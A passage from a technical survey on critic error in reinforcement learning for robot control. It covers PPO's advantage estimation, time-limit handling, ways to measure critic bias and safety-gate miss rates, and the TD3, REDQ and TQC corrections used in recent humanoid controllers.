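| 0.9 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |

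The common setting of λ = 0.95 nearly eliminates brief critic errors but removes only about a sixth of a lasting one. Raising λ to 1 would remove the rest, but it would take almost six times as many samples to keep the noise in the update the same. In their GAE experiments, Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was well below the best γ, although they regarded bias as worse than noise because even unlimited data cannot remove it.

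PPO also trains its critic towards V(sₜ) + Âₜ, and the error in that target is the second term of the formula. If every estimate is 10 too high, the targets are 8.3 too high, so fully fitting them removes 17% of the error, whereas the one-step targets in TD3 and SAC would remove 1%. PPO's targets also contain no maximum over actions, and each round's data come from states that the current policy visits. If the actor moves towards an overrated state, the next batch contains evidence that the critic overrated it. The feedback between actor and critic that inflates estimates in TD3 is therefore weaker in PPO, though a batch may still lack evidence about rare accidents.

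### Short rollouts in large simulations

Engineers mostly run PPO in simulators that move thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, which quickly produces the fresh data PPO needs for each round. *RSL-RL* (2025) describes a training library built for this purpose, which includes PPO as a core algorithm and connects to the simulators Isaac Lab, MuJoCo Playground and Genesis. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained walking policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal, taking under four minutes for flat ground and twenty for uneven terrain, and then transferred them to the real robot.

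With so many robots, each one contributes only a short run of steps, called a rollout, to an update. Rudin and colleagues found that learning struggled with fewer than 25 consecutive steps. That is half a second of simulated time, while an episode lasted up to 20 seconds. The critic has to supply the value of everything after the rollout ends. With n steps left, the error in the last state enters the advantage with the weight

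γ(γλ)ⁿ⁻¹

So λ = 1 no longer removes the bias. With 25 steps left in the rollout, an error of 10 in the critic's value for the last state shifts the advantage by 7.8 at λ = 1 and by 2.3 at λ = 0.95. On the final step, the shift is 9.9 for any λ. When Rudin and colleagues added robots but kept the batch size fixed, so that each robot took fewer steps, performance eventually dropped sharply. They attributed the drop to the short time horizon but did not measure how much of it came from critic error.

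Adding robots reduces noise but not the critic's bias. A batch of 98,304 steps, for example, is 48 times the 2,048 typical of earlier benchmarks, which would cut the noise by a factor of about seven if the samples were independent. But if the critic overrates a state, it does so for every robot that reaches that state, so the error doesn't average out.

Short rollouts also distort the weights in GAE. In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out that all the weight meant for longer estimates falls on the longest one available. With ten steps left and λ = 0.95, that estimate gets 63% of the weight instead of about 3%. Their correction spreads the weight over the shorter estimates, which reduces noise but relies more on the critic. PPO learned substantially faster on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, when the correction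 was applied up to the step where each episode ended. Noise was probably a bigger problem there than critic bias.

### What clipping and normalisation do to the error

Clipping removes a sample's influence once ρ exceeds 1.2 if the estimated advantage is positive, or once ρ falls below 0.8 if it is negative. This keeps one badly overrated action from dominating a round. In the original PPO experiments on seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2. With neither clipping nor another penalty on policy change, it averaged −0.39 because its score on one task was very negative.

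Clipping limits how far the policy moves but does not correct its direction. Each round starts at ρ = 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient, so the first step follows a wrong advantage in full. The limit also resets each round, so an action whose probability rises by 20% per round is more than ten times as probable after 13 rounds. The change in a single round can also exceed 20%, because all samples share the network's weights and updates for other samples can move ρ past the limit.

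Clipping can also disturb the cancellation that makes the critic's error in the current state harmless. Suppose a state has two equally likely actions with true advantages of +2 and −2, and the critic's value for that state is 10 too low, so the estimated advantages are +12 and +8. At first the better action becomes more likely because its estimate is larger. Once its ρ passes the clipping limit of 1.2, its samples stop contributing to the gradient, and the remaining samples only make the worse action more likely. With only two actions, this just keeps the policy near the limit.

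In a less artificial test for *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on an eight-step chain. With 64 updates per batch, the interaction between critic error and clipping was about five times as large for a slow-learning critic as for a fast-learning one. With 16 updates per batch, clipping never became active.

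Many implementations also normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. The subtraction removes any error that is the same throughout the batch. The division gives every batch the same spread, however small the real differences between actions have become. If true advantages vary by 0.1 late in training and critic error varies by 1, the normalised update is full-sized and consists mostly of error. Normalisation keeps the order of the advantages within a batch, so an action that ranks first because of critic error still ranks first.

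### Falls and time limits

A simulated episode can end because the robot falls or because time runs out. A fall really does end the stream of rewards. A time limit usually exists only to give the robot a fresh start, and the task would otherwise go on. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the correct one-step target for each case:

- after a fall, r
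- after a time limit, r + γV(s′)

Take a robot that earns 1 per step and never falls, so that its true value is 100. If the program treats the time limit as a real end, and the critic does not know how much time is left, every state seems to have a small chance of being the last. With episodes of N steps, one-step training would settle where

V = 1 + γ(1 − 1/N)V

which is about 91 for 1,000 steps and 67 for 200. Continued walking looks less valuable than it is. The last action before the limit also gets no credit for the state it leaves the robot in, so a step that ends in balance gets the same target as one that leaves the robot toppling.

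Pardo and colleagues saw the effect of that incentive when they gave a simulated one-legged Hopper the remaining time as an input. Trained with PPO, it learned to leap forward and fall just as time ran out. That is sensible if only the distance covered within the limit counts, but not for a robot that has to keep going. With the correct target at time limits, a Hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps.

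The distinction between time limits and other episode endings matters more in massively parallel training, because time limits fall in the middle of data collection. Rudin and colleagues added the critic's estimate of future reward whenever time ran out, and noted in 2021 that the popular Stable-Baselines library ignored this distinction. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reported significant improvements from including estimated reward beyond the time limit, particularly for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, that often reach it.

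The opposite mistake, treating a fall as a time limit, is more dangerous. If every fall resets the robot, the critic never learns what follows one, so its estimate for a fallen state is extrapolated from similar states. Suppose that estimate is 90, the value just before the fall was 100, and the reward for the last step was 0. The correct target is 0, which gives a residual of −100. With the mistaken target and a discount factor of 0.99, the residual is 0.99 × 90 − 100, or about −11, so the penalty for falling is only about a ninth of what it should be.

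### How accurate PPO critics are

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained PPO on simulated walking robots and compared the critic's predictions with the returns the robots earned. On data held back from training, the critic predicted its own targets well but missed the true values by about 50%. The targets included the critic's own earlier estimates, so a low training loss did not show that the values were right.

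Even so, agents trained without a critic earned little more than a tenth of the reward that agents with one did. This fits the formula above, in which a large part of the critic's error cancels. A more accurate critic would have helped further, since near-true values reduced the noise in the gradient much more than the learned values did.

With about 2,000 samples per update, the gradient estimate correlated poorly with a reference computed from millions of samples, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative. Late in training on a simulated humanoid, PPO's steps often raised its objective while lowering the true reward, even with far more data. The robots still kept improving, and *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) likewise concluded that PPO's rough gradient estimates were good enough to solve the Hopper task. These experiments used small networks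 and batches by today's standards, so the 50% figure may not hold for a humanoid controller trained across thousands of simulators.

### Bounds on the gradient bias

Su and colleagues proved a limit on the bias that critic error causes in PPO's expected gradient. For long episodes it is at most

G × γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) × the largest value error

where G bounds how strongly the log-probability of an action responds to the actor's weights. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 the middle factor is 0.83. In D'Oro and Jaśkowski's bound for actors that follow the critic's slope, only slope errors count. In this one, only value errors do. It holds for fresh data from the current policy, a fixed critic and correct values at the end of the rollout.

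The wider analysis covers the case where the actor and critic learn together and reuse each batch. Its bound on the resulting errors is tighter when the critic learns quickly relative to the actor. The proof assumes that the critic can represent the true values and learns from complete returns, so it does not cover ordinary neural-network PPO.

Döring and colleagues bound the part of the bias that comes from clipping and from reusing data after the policy has changed. This part is at most a constant times |θ − θ_old|, the distance the actor's weights have moved since the data were gathered. The theorem assumes that the advantages are exact. Their convergence result for sampled data instead assumes that the advantage estimates have a bias of at most δ, which adds a term of 12T²Π²δ² to the bound on the squared gradient, where T is the episode length and Π plays the same role as G. With T =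 1,000, Π = 1 and δ = 0.01, this term is 1,200, which is far too large to be useful in practice. Döring and colleagues describe their constants as huge and meant to give structural understanding.

Critic error affects the partial safety guarantee from Mestres and colleagues, because its margin for exceeding a safety limit depends on the bias in the estimates. For PPO, they cite Döring and colleagues' theorem on clipping and data reuse, which does not account for the error of a learned critic. They also cite a separate result for actor-critic methods but do not calculate the bias of the critics used to train their humanoid and drone controllers. An engineer would have to measure the critic's error to calculate the margin.

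## Measuring the critic's error during training

In a simulator, an engineer can estimate an action's true value by Monte Carlo estimation. The engineer places the robot in a chosen state, has it take the action and then follow the policy, repeats this many times, and averages the discounted returns. The critic's estimate minus this average is the critic's error, plus some sampling noise.

### A procedure

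The steps below test a reward critic and a cost critic together. The numbers are a reasonable starting point.

1. Save the actor and the critics at several points in training, and test each saved set without updating it.
2. Choose 200 test states. Take half from recent episodes and place the other half near hazards.
3. In each state, fix the first action and record each critic's estimate for it. A PPO critic estimates V(s), so let the policy choose the first action.
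4. Run the policy from there 20 times with different random seeds, adding up the discounted rewards and the discounted costs separately.
5. Average the 20 totals and subtract them from the estimates. Keep the result for every state.

This takes 4,000 runs, which a simulator with thousands of parallel robots can finish in one pass.

Mistakes in measuring the return can look like critic error. At a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, stopping the measurement after 200 steps leaves out 13 of a true value of 100, while stopping after 500 leaves out less than 1. Using the critic's own estimate for the missing part would add its error to the measurement. SAC's reward critic includes the future bonus for randomness, so the measured return must also include it from the second step on. TD3's exploration noise should be off during measurement, but SAC and PPO actors must still sample their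 actions randomly.

### Protocols in the literature

Fujimoto and colleagues started their 1,000 episodes from states in the replay buffer. These states cover more situations than the robot's usual starting position, including some that only earlier policies reached. But they compared the average return with the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states, so overestimates in some states can cancel underestimates in others.

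Wu and colleagues checked cost critics by averaging the discounted cost of 100 episodes under the current policy. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 episodes in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Both groups found that the critics underestimated costs. A policy's average cost is the right quantity for checking the Lagrange multiplier, but it gives little information about the few states near a hazard, and 100 episodes may not include any accidents.

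In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran new episodes and, at every step, compared the critic's estimate with the return from that point on. They reported the mean and standard deviation of the errors, scaled by the average return so that results from early and late in training are comparable. In their view, the standard deviation matters as much as the mean, because an error that is the same everywhere does not change which action looks best. For a cost critic, though, even a uniform error matters, because the cost limit is fixed.

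Measuring the critic's error against only one return per state makes the spread of the errors look larger than it is. If the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 5 and the returns from any one state have a standard deviation of 10, the measured standard deviation is √(25 + 100), or 11.2. Averaging the returns from 20 runs per state, the number used in *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (2021), reduces it to 5.5.

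### Splitting the results

Suppose a cost critic is 0.1 too high in 900 test states in open space and 0.9 too low in 100 test states near people. Its average error is zero, but it underestimates cost where accidents happen. Gao and colleagues point out that underestimating cost in a dangerous region leads the policy into that region, while overestimating it keeps the policy away. Evaluations should therefore split results by distance from the nearest hazard or, for a walking robot, by time before a fall.

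Errors in the reward critic and the cost critic also need to be reported separately, because they can cancel in the combined objective. If the multiplier on cost is 0.5, a reward estimate that is 2 too high and a cost estimate that is 4 too high cancel, and the combined objective looks accurate.

The critic's error can also differ between familiar and unfamiliar actions. In each test state, the engineer can compare the error for a stored action, the actor's current action and an action unlike any in the buffer. If the reward critic overrates the actor's action much more than the stored one, the actor has probably moved towards an error. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) measured the signed error across the whole action range in a problem with one state and a one-dimensional action. Both the bias and the variance of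 the error correlated well with the policy's performance. A robot with 12 joints has too many possible actions to cover with a grid, so a test has to sample a few directions in the action space.

### Checking the slope

TD3 and SAC also need the critic's slopes to be accurate, and the value test does not measure them. Saglam and Kalogerias call it an open problem whether critics in leading algorithms have accurate slopes even when their values are accurate.

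To check, compute the critic's action gradient at the actor's action. Move the action a short distance h along that direction and the same distance against it, and run the policy from both. The measured slope is

(average return forwards − average return backwards) / 2h

and the critic's prediction for it is the length of the gradient. If the measured slope is negative, following the critic in that state makes the policy worse. For SAC, the comparison should average over several actions drawn from the policy.

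In the example of the robot choosing its speed, the rippled critic had a slope of −9.6 at 0.35 m/s. Test runs at 0.30 and 0.40 m/s would average 4.6 and 4.9, which gives a slope of +3. The critic's slope must be computed by differentiating the network, as in the actor's update. The critic's values at 0.30 and 0.40 m/s happen to be correct, so a slope computed from them would also be +3 and hide the error.

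Dividing by a small distance magnifies noise. If returns have a standard deviation of 5 and h is 0.05, estimating the slope with a standard error of 1 takes 5,000 pairs of runs. Giving both runs in a pair the same random seed cancels much of the noise, and if the paired returns then have a correlation of 0.99, 50 pairs are enough. Foot contacts can lower this correlation, because a tiny change in action may decide whether a foot slips.

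### How well a test can measure a rare cost

Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and collisions happen early enough that discounting is negligible. The cost critic's estimate is 0.002. In 1,000 test runs the robot collides 4 times, so the measured cost is 0.004, twice the estimate. The exact 95% confidence interval is 0.0011 to 0.0102, so the true cost could be anywhere from about half the critic's estimate to about five times it. The test therefore doesn't establish that the estimate is too low, or whether the policy meets a cost limit of 0.005.

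Narrowing the interval to ±25% of the measured value would take about 15,000 runs. A test of 100 runs would have a 67% chance of producing no collisions, and that result would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%.

Measuring the collision rate takes fewer runs from states where collisions are common. If 20% of runs from a state end in a collision, 100 runs measure the rate to within about 8 percentage points. These runs test the critic where its errors matter most, but they do not give the policy's average collision rate, because ordinary episodes seldom reach such states.

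### The missed-danger rate

Some controllers use a cost critic as a gate, which passes an action if its estimated danger is below a threshold and otherwise blocks or replaces it. The most important measure of a gate is its missed-danger rate, the share of dangerous actions that it passes.

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, measured this for a critic that estimates the worst future violation instead of the total cost. In three simulated tasks, the critic had classed the action as safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that were followed by a violation. The highest rate came from a drone task, even though 94.4% of the steps classed as safe in that task were safe. That percentage was high mainly because most steps were safe to begin with. In two other tasks the robot committed no violations,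 so the rate could not be calculated.

The test counted a step as dangerous if a violation occurred at any later time in the episode, so a harmless action could count as a miss because of a mistake the policy made afterwards. The test also covered only actions that the robot carried out. A cleaner test of the gate would start near hazards, try a range of actions (including ones the gate blocks) and switch to the best available recovery controller after each. An action would count as dangerous if recovery from it often failed. Even if the gate missed none of 30 dangerous actions, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%.

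The miss rate means little without the number of false alarms, because a gate that blocks everything misses nothing. Warning time matters too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) reported all three measures for a simulated four-legged robot under stronger pushes than in training.

| | Their critic, flat ground | Their critic, uneven ground | SafeFall, flat ground | SafeFall, uneven ground |
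|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes predicted safe | 8.0% | 17.6% | 16.8% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted unsafe | 7.4% | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before failure | 0.60 s | 0.50 s | 0.24 s | 0.34 s |

Ju and colleagues trained their critic on flat ground, and it missed danger more than twice as often on uneven ground, so an error rate measured in training conditions may not hold elsewhere. Their error rates are also rough. They use only the last five steps of each episode, when a fall is easiest to predict, and they are inconsistent with the paper's reported overall accuracy of about 60%.

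### Ensemble disagreement

Test runs are too slow to repeat at every training step. Ensemble disagreement is faster to compute. The engineer trains several critics from different random weights and takes the standard deviation of their estimates, which tend to differ more where the critics have less data.

Disagreement between critics measures only the part of their errors that differs. If critic j's error is c + uⱼ, where c is the part all critics share, disagreement depends only on the uⱼ. For example, if five critics are each about 30 too high and differ from one another by about 1, their disagreement is about 1. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses ensembles of judges that score responses, and concludes that their scores and disagreement cannot reveal a shared error without an outside reference or further assumptions. Measured returns provide that reference for a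 critic.

Critics can share errors because they learn from the same replay buffer. If it holds 500 fast passes without a collision, for example, every critic would overrate speed. Splitting the data among the critics may not help much. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), critics trained on separate parts of a dataset still differ too little, which makes a policy more likely to choose unfamiliar actions.

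Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, analysed ensembles of very wide critic networks that learn from a fixed dataset. In their formula, disagreement between the critics depends on the initial weights and on which states and actions the data cover. The formula does not include the recorded rewards, so a sensor that mislabels collisions as safe would leave disagreement unchanged. They also studied critics that learn from a shared target, the average estimate minus the disagreement. This target is meant to keep estimates low, but in 221 of 1,000 toy simulations it raised them. Giving each critic its own target prevents this.

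Few of the available tests compare disagreement with a critic's true error. In the 18 simulated tasks of *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), disagreement between two critics early in training explained 77% of the variation across tasks in how much critics from separate training runs differed. But those critics could all share the same bias, which comparing them would not reveal. Wu and colleagues plotted disagreement and the error of their cautious cost estimate during training. The plot shows whether the two shrink together, but not whether they are large in the same states.

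*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) compared the disagreement between networks with their true error, but in world models, which predict what happens next instead of a value. Unfamiliar actions multiplied the physical error by 2.6 but disagreement by only 1.2. A change that the networks could not observe had no effect on disagreement because their inputs stayed the same. For the same reason, disagreement between critics could fail to reveal a slippery floor or a heavier load.

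An engineer who has the Monte Carlo results can test calibration by sorting the test states by disagreement and checking whether the measured error rises with it. The engineer can also count how often the measured value lies within two standard deviations of the ensemble's average. For well-calibrated, normally distributed errors, this should be about 95% of the time, allowing for sampling noise. If it is 60% near hazards, disagreement understates the error there, even if the overall figure is close to 95%.

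### Substitutes on hardware

Researchers cannot repeatedly return a real robot to the exact state it was in before a stumble, but its recordings contain one outcome for each state it visited. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes how to estimate the critic's bias from these outcomes during training by averaging the difference between each estimate and the return that followed. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses observed returns to correct the critic as it learns.

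The recordings should come from the current policy. *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory* (2021) found that stored returns from earlier, weaker policies were always lower than the critic's estimates. Even a perfect critic would seem to overestimate when compared with such returns. It is therefore best to freeze the policy for a batch of episodes and keep those episodes out of the critic's training data. If a recording stops before the task does, its last few hundred steps have incomplete returns and should not count.

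In principle, one can also estimate the slope from small random changes to the robot's actions, with the identity that Na and Lee use. But if the standard deviation is 10 for the returns and 0.05 for the changes, estimating the slope with a standard error of 1 takes about 40,000 actions, so slope checks are best done mostly in simulation.

Recordings also contain few near-accidents. Engineers can repeat some of them using a padded dummy in place of a person, or a harness that catches a falling robot. They have to simulate the rest, after checking that simulated and recorded returns agree in ordinary states.

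### Symptoms, causes and next checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost is below the limit, measured cost above it | Cost critic too low near hazards; estimate discounted but measurement not | Use the same discount for both, then split the error by distance from hazards |
| Estimated reward keeps rising, measured return does not | Actor moving towards overrated actions | Compare the error for the actor's actions and for stored actions |
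| Training loss is low, measured error is high | Targets contain the critic's own error; falls treated as time limits | Inspect the targets at the end of episodes |
| Average error is near zero, but the policy gets worse | Errors of opposite sign; wrong slopes | Look at the spread of errors, then run the slope check |
| Values are accurate, slopes are wrong | Narrow ripples in the critic; sudden jumps in reward | Repeat the slope check with larger and smaller h |
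| Critics agree, but measured error is high | Shared data or shared targets | Add test data from the states where they are wrong, and try separate targets |
| Gate misses more danger on new terrain | Critic trained on too narrow a range of conditions | Measure misses, false alarms and warning time for each terrain |
| Test runs contain no violations | Safe policy; too few runs; starting states too easy | Calculate the upper end of the confidence interval, then start nearer to hazards |
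| Critic looks accurate in simulation but not on recordings | Simulator differs from the robot; recordings come from older policies | Repeat the comparison with new episodes from the frozen policy |

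## Correcting the reward critic

TD3 uses four remedies for critic error. It took slowly changing target networks from its predecessor, DDPG, and added the minimum of two critics, noise on the target action and delayed actor updates. All but the last appear in the formula for the critic's target:

y = r + γ min(Q′₁(s′, a′), Q′₂(s′, a′)), where a′ = μ′(s′) + noise

Q′₁, Q′₂ and μ′ are slowly changing copies of the two critics and the actor. Both critics train towards the same y.

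### What each remedy does

Using the lower of the two critics' estimates reduces overestimation in the target, because the critics start from different random weights and one may not overrate an action that the other does. Fujimoto and colleagues call this clipped double Q-learning. They also tried an older method, double Q-learning, in which each critic supplies the other's target. That would remove the bias if the critics' errors were independent, but the critics learn from the same replay buffer and from each other, so some overestimation remained. With the minimum, the target is never higher than it would be with the first critic alone.

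Target networks limit the error that builds up through bootstrapping. The copy's weights θ′ move a small step towards the critic's weights θ:

θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′

After every second critic update, TD3 moves its slow copy of each critic 0.5% of the way towards that critic's current weights (τ = 0.005). At this rate, a copy would need about 280 critic updates to close half the gap to a fixed critic. The critic therefore trains towards a nearly fixed target and has time to fit it, but the slow copy does not remove any bias already in the target.

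Delayed actor updates give the critic more time to correct an error before the actor follows it further, which weakens the feedback between the two. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce error more, but they updated the actor once every two critic updates because a longer delay would have left it with too few updates to learn.

Adding noise to the target action reduces the effect of narrow peaks in the critic on the target. On an action scale from −1 to 1, TD3 uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, clipped at ±0.5. For the robot that chooses a speed between 0 and 1 m/s, the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s, which is enough to average out about 99% of the ripple in the target.

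The noise also lowers the estimated value of actions that are close to much worse ones. Suppose an action is worth 100, but any action more than 0.1 above it makes the robot fall and is worth 0. Averaged over the noise, the first action is worth only about 69. An action worth 95 that is 0.4 below the point where falls begin averages about 93, so it now ranks higher.

### The 2018 ablation

Fujimoto and colleagues removed the three new remedies one at a time and kept the target networks throughout. They trained each version for one million steps with 10 random seeds. The table gives the average return over the last 10 evaluations of each run.

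| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the two-critic minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without noise on the target action | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without all three | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

The minimum made the largest difference on Ant, a four-legged robot. Adding it alone to the version with none of the three remedies raised the return from 564 to 3,819. It didn't help on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where the return was 260 higher without it. That gap is small, since the full method's best returns varied by about 860 from seed to seed. On Hopper, no single remedy raised the return much, but combining them tripled it.

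These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks had only two hidden layers, of 400 and 300 units, and were trained on data from one simulated robot at a time. The results show that each remedy can help and that how much it helps depends on the task, but they don't show which remedies a humanoid controller needs today.

### The price of the minimum

The minimum always selects the more negative of two errors, so errors that would otherwise average out no longer do. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, give a formula for normally distributed errors. If both critics have an average error b and a standard deviation σ, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the expected error of the minimum is

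b − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

For two independent standard normal errors, b is 0, σ is 1 and ρ is 0, so the minimum is too low by 0.56 on average. If this error were repeated at every step with a discount of 0.99, it would accumulate to about −55. Taking the higher of the two estimates instead would produce an overestimate of the same size.

The correction is the right size only if b equals the second term. If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the correction shrinks to 0.18, because taking the minimum corrects for disagreement between the critics but not for errors they share.

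Saglam and colleagues compared TD3's estimates with measured returns on six simulated tasks. The estimates were too high at first and later too low. The gap kept growing on Ant but levelled off on Humanoid. To correct this, they added a third critic and took min(max(Q₁, Q₂), Q₃), which halves the expected error for independent critics from −0.56 to −0.28. This method matched or outperformed TD3 on 12 tasks.

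Low estimates can also discourage exploration, because the actor avoids good actions with low estimates and the robot gathers no data on them. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that taking the minimum may cause underestimation, but they consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation because the policy update does not spread the low values of actions that the actor avoids.

That reply holds for an action the critic underrates relative to its alternatives. It does not cover the actions the actor chooses, because taking the minimum of the critics' estimates lowers the values of those actions too, and those values enter the next training targets. If the resulting bias is similar across states and actions, it hardly changes which action ranks first.

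Even a uniform bias can matter when a robot can fall. The target after a fall contains no estimate of the future, so it stays accurate while the estimated values of all other states drop. A robot that earns 0.4 per step has a true value of 40. With a bias of −55, the critic's estimate for continued walking would be −15, which is worse than the 0 for falling. This case is extreme, but it is easy to check for.

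### When each bias helps

*Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning* (Turcato, Sinigaglia and colleagues, 2024) describes a small problem in which either overestimation or underestimation can help. A negative action ends the episode with a reward of 0. Any other action leads to a random reward that varies by up to 5 either side of its mean. When the mean was +1, an algorithm that used the higher of two critics' estimates learned well, and one that used the lower estimate struggled. When the mean was −1, the result was reversed. Overestimation helps if the uncertain option is good, because it encourages the robot to try that option, and underestimation helps if the option is bad.

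A further experiment varied the target in TD3 on standard robot tasks, with 10 seeds each. The minimum of the two critics' estimates worked best on Ant, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the maximum worst, and the mean in between. On Swimmer and Reacher, a two-jointed arm, the order was roughly reversed.

One possible explanation, which Turcato and colleagues did not test, is that episodes in the first four tasks can end early, usually in a fall, while Reacher and Swimmer, like HalfCheetah, always run to the time limit. If a robot can fall, unfamiliar actions are more often bad, so a critic that tends to underestimate their value is a better fit.

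### Adjusting the correction with more critics

With two critics, the choice is between the minimum, the mean and the maximum. Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning (REDQ), which Chen and colleagues introduced, allows finer control. It trains N critics, and for each update it draws M of them at random and uses their minimum:

y = r + γ(min over the M critics of Q′ᵢ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′))

The last term is SAC's bonus for randomness. The actor follows the average of all N critics, which smooths out their individual errors.

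Chen and colleagues proved that, if the critics' errors are independent with a mean of zero, the bias in the target depends on M, the number of critics in the minimum, but not on N, the total number of critics. Engineers can therefore use M to set the bias and N to reduce the noise. For independent standard normal errors, the minimum is too low by 0.56 with two critics, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. M can also be fractional. With M = 1.5, half the updates use one critic and half use two, so the average error is −0.28. Real critics share data and targets, so these figures are only a guide.

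In the experiments, REDQ trained N = 10 critics, took the minimum over a random M = 2 of them to compute each target, and updated the critics 20 times for every step the robot took. SAC with the same number of updates did poorly on Ant and Humanoid, and its errors varied widely between states. REDQ underestimated values slightly and almost uniformly, and it learned much faster. When M was too large, the estimates became so low that learning broke down. Taking the minimum over the whole ensemble caused the same problem when there were more than three critics.

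REDQ's main drawback is computation. It makes 200 critic updates per environment step, compared with two for ordinary SAC, and *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as computationally intensive. An ensemble of five critics already helped a great deal on Ant. REDQ makes most sense when environment steps are hard to collect, as on a physical robot.

### Adjusting the correction with quantiles

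Truncated quantile critics (TQC) use a distributional critic, which predicts the range of possible returns as well as their average. Each critic outputs 25 values, called atoms, that stand for equally likely returns. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* describes how the method builds its target:

1. Pool the atoms of five critics for the next state and action, which gives 125.
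2. Sort them and drop the highest few, typically about 8%.
3. Discount the remaining atoms and add the reward, as in SAC. Train every critic to match the resulting distribution.

Dropping one more atom changes the target only slightly, whereas taking the minimum over one more critic changes it a lot. Pooling the atoms also helps if one critic is badly wrong, because most of the dropped atoms will then come from that critic. The actor maximizes the average of all the atoms, since truncating again would apply the correction twice.

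The size of the correction depends on how random the returns are as well as on how wrong the critic is. If returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, dropping the top 8% lowers the average by about 1.6, even if the critic is exactly right. The average falls more for states with more variable returns. This may be useful for a robot that should avoid gambles, but it makes the estimate less accurate.

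TQC scored higher than SAC and TD3 on all the standard benchmark tasks in the original experiments. On Walker it averaged 7,030, compared with 5,760 for SAC and 5,110 for TD3. However, the researchers chose the number of dropped atoms per critic, from 0 to 5, for each task, which gave TQC an advantage over methods with fixed settings. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes that TQC is sensitive to this number and that the best value differs between environments.

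### What works for humanoids

Recent humanoid controllers mostly combine two critics with some form of distributional critic. The usual form is a categorical critic, which divides a fixed range of returns into bins and predicts the probability of each. Its estimate cannot fall outside this range, so any overestimate is bounded, but the engineer has to choose a range that contains the true values.

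Whether the minimum or the mean of the critics' estimates works better seems to depend on layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady scale. *FastTD3* used no layer normalisation, and the minimum generally worked better, though the best choice varied by task. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* added layer normalisation, and the mean worked better when a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk on rough ground. The resulting recipe produced controllers for the real robot. A likely reason for the difference is that a normalised critic gives fewer extreme estimates for unfamiliar actions, so there is less error for the minimum to correct.

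Later systems have not settled the question. *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the minimum, even in a group of tasks where it used layer normalisation, but did not compare the minimum with the mean. Its critic predicts the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution of returns, so it needs no fixed range. It takes smaller steps when the predicted spread is large. This critic beat a categorical critic with the same type of actor on all nine tasks compared, with roughly twice the return on one balancing task. Part of the advantage may come from the range chosen for the categorical critic, which was very sensitive to that choice on a basketball task. The controllers also worked on a real G1 robot without further training.

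*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the critic itself more stable. It limits the size of the critic's weights and internal signals, and makes only two updates for every 1,024 new records so that errors have fewer chances to build up through bootstrapping. REDQ makes 20 updates per record. FlashSAC can make so few because its 1,024 simulated robots supply data quickly and each update uses a large batch. With FlashSAC, a G1 climbed real stairs after about four hours of training, whereas PPO needed nearly 20.

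| System | Normalisation | Two critics combined by | Type of critic | Compared minimum with mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastTD3 (2025) | None in the critic's layers | Usually the minimum | Categorical | Yes, minimum generally better |
| FastSAC (2025 recipe) | Layer | Mean | Categorical | Yes, mean better |
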